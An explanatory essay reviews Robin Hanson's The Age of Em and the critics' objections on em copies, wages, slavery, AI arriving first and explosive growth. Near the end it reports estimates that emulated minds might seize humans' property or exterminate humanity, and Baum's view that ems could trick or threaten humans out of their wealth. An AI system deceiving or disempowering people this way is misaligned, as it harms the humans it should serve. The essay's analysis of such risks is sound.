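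Ems would know each clan by a single name. In the 2012 talk, Hanson imagines meeting a George for the first time and already knowing his history, character and tastes. Reputation would therefore be valuable to the whole clan. Lenders could refuse to deal with any George if another had defaulted on purpose, and courts could hold the clan responsible for what one copy did before it ended. Friendships are harder to arrange when everyone keeps being copied, so Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members would then work, socialise and retire together.

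Many copies would exist only for a day. A spur is a copy that an em makes for a short task, after which the copy ends or retires. Hanson's example is a plumber who makes 1,000 copies of himself each morning. Each does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers working only two hours a day, although almost all the hours his copies live are spent working. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, because an employer doesn't have to pay for their leisure. The disadvantage is that whatever a spur learns is lost.

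Employers would also choose how fast each em runs, since the cost is roughly proportional to speed. In a firm of 341 employees where every boss has four subordinates, 21 people fill the top three layers, and they spend much of their time in meetings with each other. Hanson suggests replacing all 21 with one em running 21 times faster, so managers would tend to be fast. Ems would also want to match the speed of the people they deal with, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes, with the faster classes having higher status.

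The faster ems run, the closer they must be to their colleagues. Most ems would meet in virtual reality, which works as long as signals arrive before anyone notices a delay. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster, takes about 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two kilo-ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart if a question and its answer are to cross without a noticeable delay. At 16 times human speed the limit is about 1,000 kilometres, and at 16 million times it is about a metre.

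Ems would thus have a strong reason to crowd together, and fewer obstacles to doing so than humans. Hanson reports that when a modern city doubles in size, productivity rises by about 10 percent per person, but the cost of traffic congestion rises by 34 percent per person. Ems could meet virtually, sending signals instead of travelling. He therefore expects most of them to live in a handful of enormous cities, or even one. Faster ems would generally pay high rents to be near the centre, though the very fastest would often be on the outskirts. Cooling pipes would take up about half the city's volume.

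If the economy doubled every three weeks, a kilo-em would experience about 57 years between doublings, which is slower change than people live with now. An em running at human speed would see its profession transformed within months. This helps explain why Hanson makes the kilo-em his typical worker. Slower ems' jobs would change before their careers ended, and faster ems couldn't hold a meeting across a large city.

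Hanson also expects that after a few centuries of experience, an em would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Its owner could shut it down, but slowing it down would cost little more. For the price of running one working kilo-em, about 1,000 retirees could live at human speed, as long as memory stayed cheap. Extrapolating from earlier eras, Hanson guesses that the age of em would last only a year or two by the calendar. A kilo-em would experience one or two thousand years in that time, while a retiree at human speed would experience only a year or two.

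### Hanson's own odds

Hanson doesn't expect all these details to be right. In the book he puts the chance of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. If his main assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations. Without assuming they hold, he puts the figure at at least 10 percent, or 5 percent in another version of the same sentence. He later gave the book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide, again without assuming they hold.

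## Where critics disagree with Hanson

When *The Age of Em* came out, critics disputed Hanson's assumption that ems would arrive before human-level AI, and AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. Other objections concern how people would treat ems and what ems would turn into, and these would apply even if ems came first.

### Whether AI arrives first

Hanson estimated how long AI would take by asking experienced researchers how far their subfields had come in the past 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, a rate at which the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He guessed that ems would take about a century. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the dates mattered less than which came first, and that he remembered earlier AI demonstrations that had been just as impressive for their time.

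In a book review on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised how Hanson forecast AI and brain emulation. Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, and relied on informal conversations instead. For emulation he relied on hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, didn't ask a single neuroscientist. To argue that extra funding would do little to speed up AI, he cited a study of crop research. Alexander also pointed out that engineers usually build something new before they can copy the biological version. For example, cars have engines rather than artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings.

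Hanson did little to defend his view that ems would come first. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he claimed more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next big social change than on how likely that was. Another reviewer, Calum Chace, called his ordering dogmatic. Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting the opposite order was no less dogmatic, which is fair but isn't a reason to expect ems first.

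By late 2026 the estimate of centuries looks badly wrong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, on an easier set of tasks. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

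Aaronson adds that he still unloads his own dishwasher, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking the jobs. AI hasn't yet replaced people everywhere, but it has come further than it would have if each 5 or 10 percent of the distance had taken 20 years.

Hanson has not abandoned the scenario. In March 2023 he forecast a transition sometime in the next few centuries in *AI risk, again*, his response to the alarm over ChatGPT. He was still giving talks on the age of em in 2026, including one at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

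Hanson's best defence holds even if ems don't come first. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he says that old technologies often survive alongside better ones. People with cars still walk, because journeys vary so much. Mental work is at least as varied, and he thinks software's main advantage over brains is that its hardware keeps improving. Ems would run on the same hardware, so they could take back some jobs that humans had lost to software. Hanson argues that even if ems earned only 10 percent of world income, his book would describe their lives fairly well.

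Hanson also thinks it very unlikely that a single research team will suddenly invent an AI that outperforms everyone at everything. So far he has been right, since several companies have comparable models. But he expected AI to become general by slowly accumulating specialised tools, whereas the same models now write software, prove theorems and analyse economic policy. If such a model can do a job for less than the cost of running an em, its maker has no reason to leave that job to ems. Ems might still find a niche, but wages would have collapsed before they did.

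### Whether ems would be free to quit

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, granted Hanson's assumptions about the technology but objected to almost everything else. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson says he is leaving aside whether ems are conscious, but he calls them our descendants and writes almost entirely about their lives. Caplan thought a neutral author would have given about half the book to biological humans. In a short assessment for Econlib (2016), he estimated that they received about 2 percent.

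Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan's complaint was about language and emphasis, and that very little happens to biological humans during the era. Caplan replied that humans becoming fabulously rich almost overnight would be a significant change. He asked how many children they would have, and what would happen to politics and religion.

The philosophy also affects the economics. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious and expects most people and their legal systems to agree. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he predicted that people would treat ems roughly as they treat characters in a video game. If so, the owners of the scans would decide whom to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, without asking the copies. Hanson's argument about wages, by contrast, begins with a lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her.

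Caplan then argues that slavery would be more profitable with ems than it was with humans. A slave owner usually can't tell whether a slave is lazy or unable to do more, so harsh quotas lead to a lot of pointless punishment. An em's owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, and see how much they produced. Every later copy would have to match that or suffer. Since the owner could also choose docile people to copy, he would seldom have to carry out the threat. Caplan concludes that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality".

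Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be murder victims. He also thought that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour. He said the best guide to ems would be the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets good work out of them by torture. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reviewed research on slavery and still found no reason to think that all ems would be slaves. Bradley Hansen, in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), thought that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong.

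Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. He said Nazi and Soviet labour camps were unproductive because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

One successful weapons project is weak evidence about a whole economy, but Caplan has found a gap in Hanson's evidence. No study of modern workers shows what happens when people can't leave and their employer knows exactly how much they can do. Much therefore depends on whether the law lets ems resign, which can't be determined from a theory of competitive markets.

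Caplan also expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life, which would make most of Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people useless. Hanson replied that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by analogy with people today.

Caplan said on Econlib that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if he was right about who gets copied. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan looked at 23 statements from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his figure to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson excluded four statements that he said Caplan had misread or not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 came from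 Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. The two were mostly scoring the same disagreement repeatedly, and neither had found independent economists to judge the statements.

### How long the era would last

Alexander doubted that ems would stay recognisably human for long. Hanson allows for small adjustments to ems' minds, but Alexander thought employers would go much further. They could give a worker the equivalent of a strong stimulant without harming a body, and reload her from a backup if it went wrong. They could also control the reward centre of her brain, so that she only ever wanted to do her current task. He saw this as a step towards an economy in which companies run by algorithms trade with each other and nobody enjoys the results.

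Hanson thought Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make even well-motivated workers more productive. A wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses, and people who build relationships with colleagues often do better than those who only do their tasks. He added that Alexander, who worked full time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays, was the sort of person an em economy would copy.

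The evidence on breaks comes from human brains, which nobody can edit. An em's owner could try thousands of changes on identical copies and keep whichever worked. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply noted that an em doing the same work with 10 percent less processing could take over a whole industry. Hanson is probably right that the first ems would need their human habits, but how long they would need them depends on how quickly researchers learn to edit minds.

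Other critics thought that conventional AI would arrive within hours of the first ems and make them obsolete. Hanson calculated a longer gap. If conventional AI is three centuries away at today's pace, and the economy doubles every 15 years, it is 20 doublings away. If ems appeared halfway through, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months in an em economy that doubled monthly. A kilo-em would experience about 830 years in that time, which is less than the ten centuries Hanson claims but still a long period.

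The obvious objection is that ems could do the AI research. Hanson considered a scenario in which a million brilliant ems, each running at a million times human speed, replaced the thousand or so AI researchers of the past. If progress rose in proportion, they would do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. He replied that these ems would cost as much as a trillion ems running at human speed, which the economy couldn't afford at first. Most innovation also comes from outside formal research, and in some cases research progress has grown only with the square root of the number of researchers.

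The square-root rule supports Hanson's argument less than he suggests. A million kilo-ems would cost about as much as a billion ems at human speed, which is affordable much earlier. They would supply a million times the old research effort. If progress grows with the square root of effort, it would be 1,000 times faster, and the remaining 150 years of work would take less than two months. Hanson's argument therefore depends on his other claim, that useful innovation comes mostly from practice across the whole economy. AI in 2026 is also plainly not 20 doublings away, so there may be no time left for an em era before it arrives.

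Even a short em era might be dangerous for biological humans. Hanson hopes ems will respect humans' property, but Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it. With 100 generations in a calendar year, the chance that at least one generation seizes it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". After an October 2016 debate, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

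Caplan assumes the risk is the same in every generation. If property rights had survived 50 generations of ems, that would be some evidence that the risk was lower than he supposed. But even a much lower risk would be alarming for a single year.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute expected ems to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. He thought Hanson's suggestion to subsidize an earlier em era was possibly dangerous, and that Hanson's book hardly considered whether creating ems was a good idea.

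Steve Fuller raised a similar worry in a review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, which Hanson quoted at length before its publication. Fuller feared that ems might come to find humans as hard to understand as humans find other primates, and so neglect them. Hanson agreed that this could happen eventually, but he worried more about whatever followed the age of em.

### Bottlenecks to growth

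Caplan called Hanson's prediction of very fast growth his "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules and shortages of key natural resources. He argued that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, everyone would have to wait for slow biological humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He later wrote that, if ems did arrive, a one-in-a-million chance of output doubling every month would be generous.

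Hanson replied that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry. He said that obstacles may delay an era, but his book is about what happens once people overcome them, and the first city or nation to do so might dominate the world. Caplan thought this missed the point, because an economy that doubles every month would keep running into new obstacles, faster and faster.

Economists who study full automation have found more support for Hanson's direction than for his speed. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), surveyed models in which capital can replace labour. Growth typically rises and workers' share of income falls. In the simplest case, the growth rate is

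g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Doubling every month requires g to be about 8.3. Even if ems reinvested everything, their equipment would have to produce more than eight times its own value every year. In rich countries today, capital produces roughly a third of its value. Plentiful workers would raise that, but an automated economy that took a year to copy itself, as recent estimates suggest, would have an A of only about 1.

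In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in this wasn't justified. At that rate the economy would double every two or three years, a much weaker claim than Hanson's.

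Korinek has since become more specific. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that Korinek warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. That would be far more growth than Caplan allows for, and it wouldn't require scanning brains.

Fuller suspected that energy would be the limit on growth. Hanson estimated that an em would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed, and doubted that energy would constrain an era of only a year or two. But output that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, so if energy use grew in step with output, after one year it would equal almost half of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Ems would have to become far more efficient, or growth would slow within the era Hanson describes.

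### One scenario in great detail

Hanson describes a single future in detail, including how people in it swear. Futurists more often sketch several, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true. If ten independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent.

Hanson cited earlier forecasts, including one by the engineer John Watkins in 1900, as evidence that forecasting can succeed. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted cameras that could send pictures around the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander attributed the mistake about the alphabet to the assumption that people will adopt whatever is most efficient, which Hanson also assumes.

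The pages on prediction markets, a long-standing interest of Hanson's, also seemed to Baum to be meant for society today. He found some of the evidence strained. For example, Hanson bases one claim about the advantages of large em cities on a popular article about Amazon's data centres. But Baum valued the use of social science in a field dominated by physicists, computer scientists and philosophers, and considered the scenario a useful baseline that others could vary.

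In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg similarly proposed looking for the smallest changes in the assumptions that would radically change the outcome, for example by making ems' lives precious or slowing the pace of change. One candidate, drawn from Caplan's objection, is a law on whether ems can resign, which would alter much of the book's scenario.

Sandberg was more confident about the economics than about the social details. He called labour that can be copied "economic plutonium" and found the case for radical growth fairly robust, whether the workers were ems or AI. Hanson's predictions about clans, retirement and the speed of managers depend on the workers being copied human minds. His argument that wages fall when a factory can make workers also applies to AI, whose early arrival has made this part of his work more urgent.
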